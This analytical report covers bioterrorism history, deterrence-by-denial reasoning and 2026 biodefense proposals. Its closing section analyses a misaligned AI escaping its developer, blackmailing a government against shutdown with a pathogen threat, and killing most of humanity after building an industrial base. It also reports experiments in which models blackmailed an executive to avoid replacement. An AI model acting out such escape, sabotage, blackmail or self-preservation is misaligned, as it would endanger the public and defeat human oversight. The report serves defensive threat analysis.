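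The sect's beliefs about the apocalypse changed several times. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that in 1985 Asahara predicted a catastrophe that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive, and finally that the sect should bring it on by attacking. Bleek thinks the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes, triggered this last change. But *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, published by ICT, an Israeli institute that studies terrorism, dates the doctrine of "survival through combat" to 1994. The date is uncertain, but in both accounts the sect expected its own members to survive.

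Aum also acted on this expectation. In the spring of 1990 Asahara gathered more than a thousand followers on the remote island of Ishigaki, while other members spread what they believed was a deadly toxin in and around Tokyo. According to ICT, the sect also tried to prove that spiritual training gave people special resistance to chemical and bacterial weapons, and attackers who think they are immune will not hold back for fear of harming themselves.

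The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), calls Aum perhaps the best example of people motivated to destroy humanity. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that the research record clearly shows this is false. Thorstad seems to be right on this narrow point, because Aum, like RISE in 1970s Chicago, expected its own members to survive. It was therefore planning a mass-casualty attack, although an extreme one. If only its 10,000 Japanese members had survived, they would have been about one in 570,000 of the world's population at the time.

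The distinction matters for defence, even though it would have made no practical difference to anyone outside the sect. Attackers who intend to survive need somewhere their weapon cannot reach, and they have a reason to avoid a disease that would eventually spread there. It's hard to say how many deaths Aum's leaders wanted. Asahara never gave a coherent explanation at his trial, and Japan executed him in 2018.

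### From failed biology to sarin

Aum made serious attempts to use two biological agents, neither of which spreads from person to person. It released what it believed was botulinum toxin in 1990 and 1993, and what it believed was anthrax in 1993. The targets included the areas around the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two US naval bases. The releases are not known to have harmed anyone, and sect members who accidentally exposed themselves also stayed healthy.

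Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a dangerous form of either organism, and that the sect would probably have failed at later stages even if it had. Aum spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from the failure of such a rich and motivated group that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than many people had supposed. Asahara, by contrast, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

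Chemical weapons were easier for Aum to make. At the launch of his study, Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The sect turned to sarin, a nerve agent. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Zanders (2016) counts three sarin attacks in about a year. In March 1994 Aum tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group but contaminated its own operators instead. In June it attacked the town of Matsumoto, killing seven people. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

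The two lethal attacks had much narrower aims than bringing about the end of the world. In Matsumoto, the sect targeted judges who were about to rule against it in a land dispute. In Tokyo, it wanted to disrupt a police raid that it expected within days, and it chose trains that passed through the station serving the National Police Agency. Even an apocalyptic group can kill for practical reasons, so its doctrine may be a poor guide to its next target.

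The police had several chances to stop Aum earlier. In 1993 people living near one of its buildings complained about a foul smell during an attempted anthrax release. Officers took samples, but no laboratory tested them until after the Tokyo attack. After the Matsumoto attack, nearly nine months before Tokyo, the police first suspected a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas, much as officials in Oregon had blamed restaurant workers.

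Police once delayed Aum's weapons work by accident. When they arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the sect assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. Bleek concludes that failed attacks can be a warning of more effective ones, and that responding firmly to lesser crimes may prevent more serious attacks.

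According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, police raided the sect's buildings two days after the Tokyo attack and arrested hundreds of people, and between 80 and 90 per cent of members left. A group with political ambitions would consider that a disaster.

### What would have protected people

In Oregon, the useful measures were ordinary public health measures for the general population. The health department began receiving reports of illness on 17 September and closed every salad bar in town on 25 September. Most patients whose date of illness is known fell ill in a second wave that began on 19 September, so a very fast response could have prevented many cases. Respirators would not have protected people from poisoned food. Vital workers needed no special protection, because the illness was usually short and never threatened the county's services.

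Postal voting protects against the poisoners' actual aim, which was to keep people from voting, better than any medical measure. Oregon has run its general elections by post since 2000, and voters have about two weeks or more to return their ballots. A stomach illness that lasts a few days would now keep hardly anyone from voting. This is a simple form of deterrence by denial because it removes the reason for the attack, even though the food is as vulnerable as before.

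If Aum's biological attacks had worked, authorities would have needed to detect them quickly and get medicines to the people exposed, roughly as in the Sverdlovsk accident. Masks would have helped only people who had a warning. The sarin attacks gave more reason to protect vital workers. Two of the dead in Tokyo were station staff at Kasumigaseki. At one large hospital, nearly a quarter of the employees who answered a survey had symptoms because they had treated patients whose clothing was contaminated. Suitable respirators and protective clothing would have helped these workers, and some equipment kept for a nerve agent attack may also be useful in an epidemic.

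Neither group had a weapon that could have left too few survivors to rebuild, so the continuity of industry was never in question. Refuges would have done almost nothing. Nobody died in Oregon, and the victims in Tokyo were commuters who had no warning and so would not have been inside a shelter. Even if Aum had released real anthrax over Tokyo and killed hundreds of thousands, the disease would not have spread beyond those exposed, and the rest of Japan and the world could have helped.

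### Why there have been so few attacks

These two cases help test two rival explanations of why biological terrorism is rare. Olvera argues that disease suits almost none of the aims attackers really have. Snyder-Beattie thinks technology has been the main limit, so he expects most of the future risk to come from non-state attackers.

Aum's attempts to make biological weapons fit Snyder-Beattie's view better. The sect could have bought explosives, but it kept returning to biology for years and failed because it lacked the skill. Its later switch to a chemical weapon that worked fits Olvera's view. A group that wants a biological weapon but settles for a chemical one will usually appear in the historical records as a chemical attacker, so the small number of biological attacks understates how many people have wanted to carry one out.

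Neither explanation fits the Rajneeshees well. Disease suited their aim, because a stomach illness looked natural, while a bomb at a polling station would have exposed them at once. They carried out their attack in 1984 with a common organism and a small laboratory. If technology were the only limit, attacks on that scale should have become fairly common since then. They have not, which suggests that attacks with limited aims are rare mostly because few people have a motive to carry them out. Snyder-Beattie's argument could still hold, because it concerns catastrophes, where the technical demands are far greater.

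A third explanation is that a taboo held terrorists back. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, written soon after the Tokyo attack, warned that Aum had weakened a long-standing psychological taboo. Several American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). About 25 years after the Tokyo attack, no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon. If the taboo had been the main barrier, more groups should have tried once Aum had broken it. Most experts before 1995, according to *Weapons of Mass Impact*, expected terrorists to keep to conventional weapons, which worked and carried fewer risks, and that view has proved more accurate.

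Many terrorists have also not wanted to kill as many people as they could. In the 1970s Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, argued that they wanted a large audience more than many deaths. Beyond a certain point, more deaths may bring a group little extra attention and drive away supporters. Thorstad cites a study in which Catherine Jefferson and colleagues list the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks as one of the field's "myths".

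The September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, are the obvious exception to Jenkins's argument, and al-Qaeda had begun work on anthrax before them. The argument describes typical terrorists, but the danger of mass casualties comes from unusual ones. It is a good reason to expect few such attacks, but a much weaker reason to think the worst of them would be limited, especially since so much of the evidence about ambitious groups comes from Aum, a single unusual case. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how the sect became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services around the world.

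### People who want everyone dead

If Aum does not count, there is little evidence of organised groups that want human extinction. In the 1990s the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group that may have consisted of very few people, called for humanity to disappear and suggested using disease. Nobody has shown that it tried to do this. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also hopes for a planet without humans, but it asks people only to stop having children.

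Individuals have gone further. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, wrote in his journal that no one should survive. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. A website linked to him expressed hope for the end of all life on Earth. But Harris and Bartkus used guns and bombs against targets near home, and neither is known to have tried to obtain a pathogen. They may have been willing to use one if they could, or the wish to kill everyone may have partly expressed rage or despair that would not have lasted through years of laboratory work.

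Ord argues that as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier, the pool of people with the means may grow thousands or millions of times larger, until it includes someone with this very rare motive. Thorstad objects that the motive is the less important half of the argument. He thinks Ord mainly needs to show that technology will soon let such a person cause an existential catastrophe, and he finds hardly any argument for that.

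Olvera reports two estimates of the pool of Americans who have the skill and access to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimates that there are 6,000 to 10,000 such people in universities, and including the private sector could raise that to as many as 30,000. Michael Montague, another specialist, puts the number in academia at only 40 to 70. They disagree about how difficult one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

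Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants everyone dead and would act on it. Among 30,000 capable people, there would be a 3 per cent chance of finding at least one such person. Among 70, the chance would be less than one in ten thousand. On either estimate, we would expect no extinction attempts so far, so we can infer almost nothing from their absence about how common the motive is. If easier technology raised the number of capable people to ten million, we would expect ten such attackers at the same rate.

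That calculation assumes that people with the skills are as likely as anyone else to want everyone dead. They may well be less likely, because long scientific training requires stability and gives people something to lose. But if the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters despite decades of training.

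## Deterring states by making attacks fail: proposals of 2026

Deterrence by denial discourages attacks by making them likely to fail, instead of by threatening punishment. Oregon's postal voting is a small example. In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center and RAND each published a biodefense plan that relies partly on denial, and both plans cover states as well as terrorists. Denial is more promising against states, because a government usually wants something from an attack and may hold back if it expects to fail, whereas someone who wants everyone dead may try even at very poor odds.

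### When an attack pays

Suppose that an attacker compares what an attack would probably bring with what it would cost. Call the chance of success p, the gain from success G and the cost C. The attack is worth making only if

p × G > C

The numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary. If G is 100, C is 30 and p is 0.6, the expected gain is 60, which is more than C, so the attacker goes ahead. If better defences cut p to 0.2, the expected gain falls to 20, which is less than C, and the attacker has no reason to proceed. The defender therefore needs to push the chance of success below C divided by G, which is 30 per cent here, but does not have to make success impossible.

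Much of the attacker's cost may be the risk of punishment. Suppose the weapons programme itself costs 5, and the attacker sees a one-in-four chance that the victim will identify it and impose a punishment worth 100. That adds 25, bringing C to 30. Better forensic science could deter this attacker even if medical defences stayed as weak as before. If it raised the chance of identification to 60 per cent, C would be 65, more than the expected gain of 60 against those defences.

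An attacker indifferent to punishment has a C of only 5. Cutting p to 0.2 does not stop it, because 20 is still more than 5. The defender would have to get p below 0.05.

The formula also assumes that an attacker who holds back loses nothing. A government that expects to lose a war may put the value of doing nothing at minus 50. An attack with an expected gain of 20 and losses of 30 has a net value of minus 10, so attacking would still be the better choice. Defences that deter a state in peacetime could therefore fail to deter it when it expects to lose a war.

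Finally, p, G and C represent the attacker's beliefs, so a secret stockpile deters nobody. Attackers can also misjudge their own abilities, as Aum Shinrikyo did for years.

### How resilience weakens a threat

A coercer would rather win a concession than carry out an attack, so what matters most is whether the target decides to concede. The target should refuse if it expects less harm from refusing than from conceding. Suppose that conceding would do a government 20 units of harm, that an attack would do 100, and that the government sees a 50% chance of an attack if it refuses. The expected harm from refusing is then 50, so the government concedes. If masks, medicines and reserve supplies would limit the harm from an attack to 30, the expected harm from refusing falls to 15, and the government can refuse, defeating the threat before any attack takes place.

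Resilience also helps against bluffs. A government threatened with a biological attack may be unable to tell whether the weapon exists, and if it is poorly prepared, it might make concessions to someone who has no weapon. Good preparation lets it refuse without finding out.

Much of the pressure comes from dread, however, so a government fears panic and deserted workplaces as well as deaths. The public also has to believe that the protection works. This favours measures that cover the general population and keep essential services running. A refuge for a thousand people would hardly change the government's decision, because it would still fear for the millions outside.

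### Harvard's case for resilience

The Belfer Center's plan, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser. The team argues that older forms of deterrence are no longer enough against biological attack. A victim may take a long time to identify the attacker, or never do so, and the attacker may be a terrorist group or a state willing to take risks. They therefore propose focusing on limiting the damage and recovering quickly, so that adversaries lose confidence that an attack would benefit them.

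They present this as an alternative to denial, but their own definition of denial includes stopping an adversary from achieving its objectives, which quick recovery does. In the formula, resilience lowers p and G. The difference is mainly in emphasis, which shifts from keeping the weapon out of the attacker's hands to limiting what the attacker can achieve with it.

The plan covers four kinds of actor: states and groups close to them, well-resourced terrorist or criminal organisations, skilled individuals and small cells, and researchers who cause an accident. States already have expert teams, so Sherwood-Randall and colleagues worry less about AI giving states information than about AI helping them design better weapons. A weapon that was easier to control, harder to trace and less prone to blowback would offer a state more gain at less risk. The reasons states have held back would then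 weaken, even if no government became more aggressive.

Their list of suspect states differs from the State Department's. They describe North Korea and Iran as assessed to be sustaining offensive programmes, but say only that China and Russia have relevant infrastructure and expertise, although the department explicitly accuses Russia of having an offensive programme. Deterring particular governments requires an agreed list of them, and on the public evidence no such list exists.

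In January 2026 the team asked scientists, security officials and biosecurity specialists for reasonable worst cases, and received more than forty. It rated a shortlist for likelihood by 2030 and for human, economic, environmental, political and geopolitical damage. The team used the results to develop three composite scenarios. In one, a network of politically motivated individuals releases a known virus in a city. In another, a terrorist group spreads a crop disease to damage an enemy's food supply.

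The remaining scenario is the hardest to deter. A state secretly releases a respiratory disease that causes almost no symptoms for more than six months and then disables or kills. The state wants to weaken a rival's armed forces and workforce without being blamed, so it makes no demand that the rival could refuse. This is closer to disablement, on the scale of one country, than to coercion.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think that a determined state could probably carry out the release. They propose deterring such a state by making early detection and attribution more likely, and by building enough response capacity that the attack would achieve little. Detection alone would not lower p much, because a government that discovered the infection in its third week would still need some way to slow its spread or treat it before symptoms began. The scenario also describes practical obstacles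 for the attacker, including blowback and the difficulty of hiding a large testing programme from foreign intelligence.

Many of the plan's recommendations would protect the general population by speeding up the response to any outbreak:

- A national monitoring system would test wastewater and use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular diseases. A dedicated trust fund would pay for it and release extra money automatically in an emergency.
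- FELIX, a US intelligence research programme for spotting signs of genetic engineering, would become a permanent service with a reference library of the traces that different laboratories leave.
- A reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines promise aircraft to the military in a crisis, would give the government rapid access to private laboratories, computing power and factories.
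- Large hospitals would keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready, and the government would invest in protective equipment, tests, treatments and prototype vaccines.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want subsidies for American drug manufacturing, modelled on the 2022 CHIPS Act for semiconductors, because the United States depends on China for many drug ingredients. This would protect the continuity of only one industry. The plan's principal recommendations contain nothing on refuges and little on the workers who run power stations and waterworks.

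According to the plan itself, biology favours the attacker, because pathogens copy themselves while defence is slow and expensive. If so, pushing p below the turning point could take far more money than the attacker spends, which weakens the case for these measures as deterrence. Domestic drug factories might be worth having anyway, but they deter only if foreign planners notice them and conclude that they would shorten an epidemic. It is hard to check what those planners believe.

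### RAND's nine measures

Also on 18 August, RAND (2026) announced *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Its lead author is Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who previously worked on AI and biosecurity for the US government. The report proposes nine measures and assumes that a capable attacker could get past any one of them.

Three of the measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example by limiting sensitive systems to approved users. One expands screening of customers and products so that suppliers notice when someone orders materials for a weapon. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* highlights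 these three because they use public health preparedness as a deterrent, while most people think of it only as a response.

The measures work on different attackers. A lone individual with few resources may give up if materials or information are out of reach. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the report's findings, says that state programmes might be immune to such controls. Deterring them means raising the costs they perceive (C) and reducing what they expect an attack to achieve (p × G). In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that safeguards on AI models will not by themselves slow a sophisticated state, but that early detection and attribution might.

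Access controls have gaps even against individuals. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She stresses that information is only one small step towards an attack, and that an attacker would still face technical and practical barriers. Tighter controls on biological data could also slow medical research, so she favours tiered access that still lets legitimate scientists use the most sensitive material.

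RAND's plan concerns only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, a threshold Guerra discusses in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). She puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so the threshold is roughly 70 million deaths, within the range of estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic.

Few states would gain from a pandemic that killed 70 million people, many of them their own citizens and allies. If a state programme caused one, it might well be by accident, as Snyder-Beattie argues. Deterrence cannot prevent accidents. Early warning and rapid response would still save lives after an accident, whereas attribution can deter only a deliberate attacker. The case for RAND's public health measures against pandemics of this size therefore does not depend on deterrence theory.

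RAND warns that some of the safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the technologies for strong deterrence and defence now largely exist, but nobody has combined them into a layered system. It also found that almost no one is trained to work between government and industry.

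### What officials chose in a simulated crisis

RAND has also run exercises on a biological crisis with the kind of people who would have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The players had to respond to the accidental pandemic and try to deter deliberate attacks at the same time.

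Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the technology and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. These measures mostly gather information. Early warning protects the general population if somebody acts on it, and intelligence on weapons programmes helps a government decide whom to deter.

The participants' recommendations depended heavily on a few earlier judgements. Some concerned AI, such as whether it merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Another was where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lie. Uncertainty about these thresholds is a problem for any strategy of punishment, because a foreign government can hardly know what would provoke retaliation if American officials have not settled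 it.

Exercises like these are good at exposing such confusion, but they are weak evidence about which defence works best. The scenario begins with an escaped virus, so an early alarm is bound to look valuable. If it had begun with an ultimatum, the players might have put attribution or stockpiles first. The participants were also working on American policy, so their choices show how they expect rivals to behave, and the rivals may behave differently. Ten sessions of about a dozen people each cannot measure how much a new monitoring system would reduce p. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) still treats deterrence as a topic for research.

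### Pandemics and weapons

Both plans assume that much of the same equipment will work against natural and deliberate outbreaks. In *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), the physician Junaid Nabi argues that this assumption has become dangerous and that the US government confuses preparing for pandemics with defending against weapons. He says the United States spent about $20 billion on pandemic preparedness in 2024 while neglecting the tools that matter most against an intelligent enemy, such as tracking suspicious orders and tracing an attack to its source.

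His objection is strongest against defences that depend on recognising known threats. Health agencies look for variants of known diseases, so an enemy could design a pathogen they would miss. He cites a test by Microsoft researchers in which AI-altered versions of known toxins got through several DNA suppliers' screening software. Updated software caught 97 per cent of them, but the researchers cautioned that comparing sequences would not be enough in future.

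A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering takes nearly the opposite view in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in War on the Rocks. The researcher argues that AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones, so defence should rest mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI.

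Which of them is right depends on the attack. If a state released a contagious disease to cause mass casualties, clean air and well-fitting masks would work whether or not the virus was natural, so pandemic spending would still be useful. Metagenomic sequencing also meets part of Nabi's complaint, because it can detect pathogens without being told which ones to look for, although analysts may struggle to recognise an unfamiliar sequence as dangerous. Nabi has the better case for covert killing, or for an attack meant to look natural. A state that wants to stay anonymous fears being identified more than it fears a vaccine, and pandemic planners have little reason to investigate who started an outbreak.

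### Does civil defence alarm rivals?

Visible protection can look like preparation for an attack. A state that plans to release a contagious disease would want to protect its own people first, so a rival may see new vaccines and masks as a warning sign. This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is less severe when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

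The calculation gives a rival some reason to worry. Suppose an attacker would suffer losses of 30, half of them from the harm a contagious weapon would do to its own population. If good masks and clean air cut that harm from 15 to 3, the total losses fall to 18, and an attack with an expected gain of 20 becomes worthwhile. Curran and Eyal concede that very good vaccines could have much the same effect.

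The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's large civil defence programme of the 1970s, which included shelters and evacuation plans for nuclear war. Some Americans took it as a sign of aggressive intent. The historian Richard Pipes, in *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War* (1977), treated it as part of a strategy for winning. American intelligence agencies examined the programme closely and were less alarmed. In *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), they judged that it would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because those leaders could not be confident that it would work.

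Unlike fallout shelters, biological protection is useful even in peacetime. Every country faces influenza, so hospital ventilation and wastewater tests have a clear peaceful purpose, and they do nothing to protect an attacker from nuclear retaliation. Vaccinating soldiers against a single rare disease is more ambiguous. In December 2002 President Bush ordered smallpox vaccination for about 500,000 military personnel, and three months later the United States invaded Iraq. An observer who took the vaccinations as preparation for a smallpox attack would have been right to expect a war but wrong to expect the use of smallpox.

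Secret laboratory work is the most alarming. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax, both for defensive research. Even some American officials worried that the work came close to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The new bioresilience institute that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose would study emerging threats continuously, so it could raise the same suspicions unless outsiders could see enough of what it did.

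A defender can reduce its rivals' alarm by starting with protections that work against any disease, publishing what it buys and sharing warning data with them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend a dialogue with China on the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology. If both countries are well protected, each has less to fear from a biological attack. Openness will not satisfy a government that is looking for a grievance, as Russia's accusations about Ukrainian laboratories suggest, but it makes such accusations harder for other countries to believe.

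### Attackers who switch, and attackers who don't care

An attacker whose plan is no longer worthwhile can choose another target or another weapon, especially if it expects to remain anonymous. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found this pattern in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell and assassinations of officials rose.

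The defender therefore has to consider the attacker's best remaining option. Suppose better masks and medicines have reduced an attack on people to an expected gain of 20 against a cost of 30. If a crop disease would bring a gain of 50, has an even chance of success and costs 10, the attacker can still expect to come out 15 ahead. The Belfer scenario about crops is useful because a country could protect all its citizens from airborne disease and still leave its crops exposed.

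Making attackers switch plans can still be a success. If a group that wanted to start a pandemic settles for a bomb, people may die, but their number is limited and the rest of the world is safe. Diverting an attack to a less protected country helps much less if the disease is contagious, because it will spread across borders. This is another reason to extend monitoring and basic protection abroad.

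For someone who wants death for its own sake, C hardly matters and every victim counts as a gain. If G is 1,000 and C is 5, the attack is worth attempting unless its chance of success is below half of one per cent, and no plan for the general population guarantees a chance that low. Threats of punishment don't deter a person who expects to die. An AI system with no territory or citizens to lose might be just as hard to punish.

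Denial can still influence apocalyptic attackers to some extent, since Aum's switch to chemicals suggests that such a sect can care whether a weapon works. An attacker may also need recruits and money, which are harder to get for a plan that looks hopeless. But a defender cannot count on discouraging these attackers, and should judge protections against them by how many people would survive an attack.

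## A misaligned AI that threatens or disables humanity

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Saying that it "wants" something here means only that it tends to act in ways that bring that thing about. Most public worry about AI and disease is about people misusing AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI experts share a fear of a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop, mainly because a malicious person might use AI to help create it.

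Nobody has ever faced an AI that used disease for its own ends, so the evidence about this kind of attacker consists almost entirely of arguments and invented scenarios. A few experiments and engineering records are relevant to parts of them.

### Immune to disease but dependent on people

Human attackers can catch the diseases they release, and most have a population or a following that an epidemic might reach. An AI cannot be infected, so it would have the resistance to germs that Aum Shinrikyo only imagined. It also has no citizens to lose, so Curran and Eyal's argument that nobody would believe a state's threat to release an extremely deadly contagious disease doesn't apply to it.

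However, computers need electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips, all of which still depend on people. If an epidemic left power stations and chip factories without workers, the AI would eventually stop too, which is a slower kind of blowback.

Existing chips could last for some time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, and attributes about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. If hardware faults continued at the same rate per chip and each permanently disabled one chip, about half the chips would still work after five years without replacements. This estimate is rough, because restarting fixes some faults while a broken cooling system can stop a whole building.

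Electricity would probably fail sooner. Gas and coal plants need fuel deliveries and nuclear plants need operators, but solar panels with batteries can run for years with little attention. An AI with its own solar supply might outlast the workers by years, but it could not grow without new chips. Chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

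An AI may also not particularly want people dead. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses why people might die if AI systems seized power. Killing people might help the AI take over or keep control, failed takeover attempts might kill many people, and later industrial growth might kill many as a side effect. In all these cases, the AI benefits because people can't resist or because it gains the land and resources they occupy, and their deaths are incidental.

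John Clark Levin expects an AI takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction, partly because people would fight back (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*). If he is right, humanity may not stay merely disabled for long, because survivors who resisted well enough to be a nuisance would give the AI a reason to kill them.

### Direct and indirect routes to catastrophe

Snyder-Beattie expects most existential biological risk (the risk of extinction or something comparably bad) to come from indirect routes, in which disease causes only part of the damage. A large part of his reason is that the attacker could be an AI. He finds a disease that kills everyone directly easier to rule out than scenarios in which AI systems seize power, compete with one another or make threats.

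A pathogen could be much less deadly if a misaligned AI used it to begin a takeover rather than to kill everyone directly. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not cause extinction, but it might be far more destructive than a takeover required. A disease that killed far fewer people could be enough if it stopped governments from finding the AI's computers and switching them off.

Snyder-Beattie's view therefore depends on how likely one thinks AI takeover is. Someone who considers it nearly impossible should give the indirect routes less weight, though the risk of an unrecoverable collapse would remain.

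### Threatening release to avoid being shut down

Blackmail requires the least from the AI. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Snyder-Beattie, Wiblin suggested that a rogue AI that claimed to have biological weapons would be in a strong position to negotiate against its own shutdown. The researcher Carl Shulman had already described an AI that threatens mutually assured destruction with such weapons in the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023).

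The AI would first copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. It would then either pretend to have a pathogen or obtain one, probably through people who did not know whom they were working for. Finally, it would tell a government that any attempt to delete it would trigger a release, and arrange for the release to happen even if every copy stopped running.

The demand would be easy to meet. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that deterring someone from acting is generally easier than compelling them to act. If an AI demanded only to be left running, the government could comply by doing nothing, and officials could give in without admitting it to the public.

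The threat also has weaknesses. People might believe that an AI about to be deleted would retaliate, because it has little to lose. They would have less reason to believe an AI that threatened to release the disease if it didn't get more chips, because carrying out the threat would endanger an otherwise safe AI and the workers who sustain it. The AI would also have to prove that the weapon existed without revealing where it was. Nothing would oblige it to stop after one concession, so a government that gave in might face new demands from a stronger AI a year later.

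In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested one small part of this scenario by giving 16 models from several developers control of email accounts in simulated companies. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The people in the test were fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. They knew of no such case in real use, and current systems are newer than those tested. The result makes it plausible that an AI would resort to threats without anyone suggesting it, but the experiments did not test whether an AI could obtain a pathogen.

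Protecting the general population matters most against blackmail by an AI, as it does against a human blackmailer, because it lets a government refuse the demands. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that such protection might make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems, a form of deterrence by denial. If the blackmailer is an AI, the government must also be able to switch it off and still run its hospitals, power grid and payments. If those services depend on the AI, it has leverage even without a pathogen.

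### Knocking humanity down and rebuilding

Snyder-Beattie credits Greenblatt with the idea that an AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons and rebuilding afterwards, with further attacks on any survivors. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt himself describes a less risky plan, in which the AI builds "an independent industrial base" with everything it needs to recover industrial civilisation before it kills almost all humans.

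In his version, the AI escapes from its developer, perhaps while a copy stays behind to help. It runs an operation on outside servers, builds up the industrial base, and then releases one or more biological weapons that kill a huge fraction of humanity fairly quickly. Afterwards it must hold off the survivors and keep its machines working long enough to expand.

Greenblatt thinks this is technically feasible, but he asks, "did the AI screw itself over?" Without people to maintain it, the AI's equipment might decay. The AI would therefore need robots, loyal human helpers, or people it kept alive and forced to work. He has not worked out how soon enough robots would be available, and he is unsure how many robots people would destroy once they suspected an AI was behind the epidemic.

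Greenblatt believes AIs of roughly human ability could carry out the plan if they were fast and very well coordinated. Humans don't attempt it because hardly anyone wants to, and because a large conspiracy has to recruit people who may talk. A quarrel among the Rajneeshees' leaders exposed their poisonings in Oregon, but copies of one AI might never quarrel.

The industrial base is also the plan's weak point, because a site with its own power, machines and workers is harder to hide than a vial of pathogen. Investigators can look for missing chips, unexplained electricity use and companies whose owners nobody has met. A smaller base would be easier to conceal, but it would recover more slowly and be more vulnerable to survivors.

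How much damage the AI must do depends on how quickly it could grow after the attack compared with how quickly the survivors could recover. If its industry doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Survivors without factories would hardly increase in number over that time. The AI could therefore leave millions of people alive as long as they stayed disorganised for a decade. A refuge would protect its occupants from the epidemic, but by the time they came out, the AI might be too strong for them to defeat.

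The best protection against this course is therefore to keep vital workers healthy and industry running. A society that still had electricity, communications and working armed forces after the first wave could look for the AI's base while that base was still small. Masks for the general population would also help, partly because fewer deaths would mean less disruption, but they would not be enough if the power stations stopped.

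### Waiting until machines can replace people

Greenblatt thinks the most plausible course may be that people give the AI everything it needs. In this scenario, the AI appears helpful, secretly sabotages research that might expose it, and waits while people build factories and robots. It acts only once its advantage is overwhelming and people have become an obstacle.

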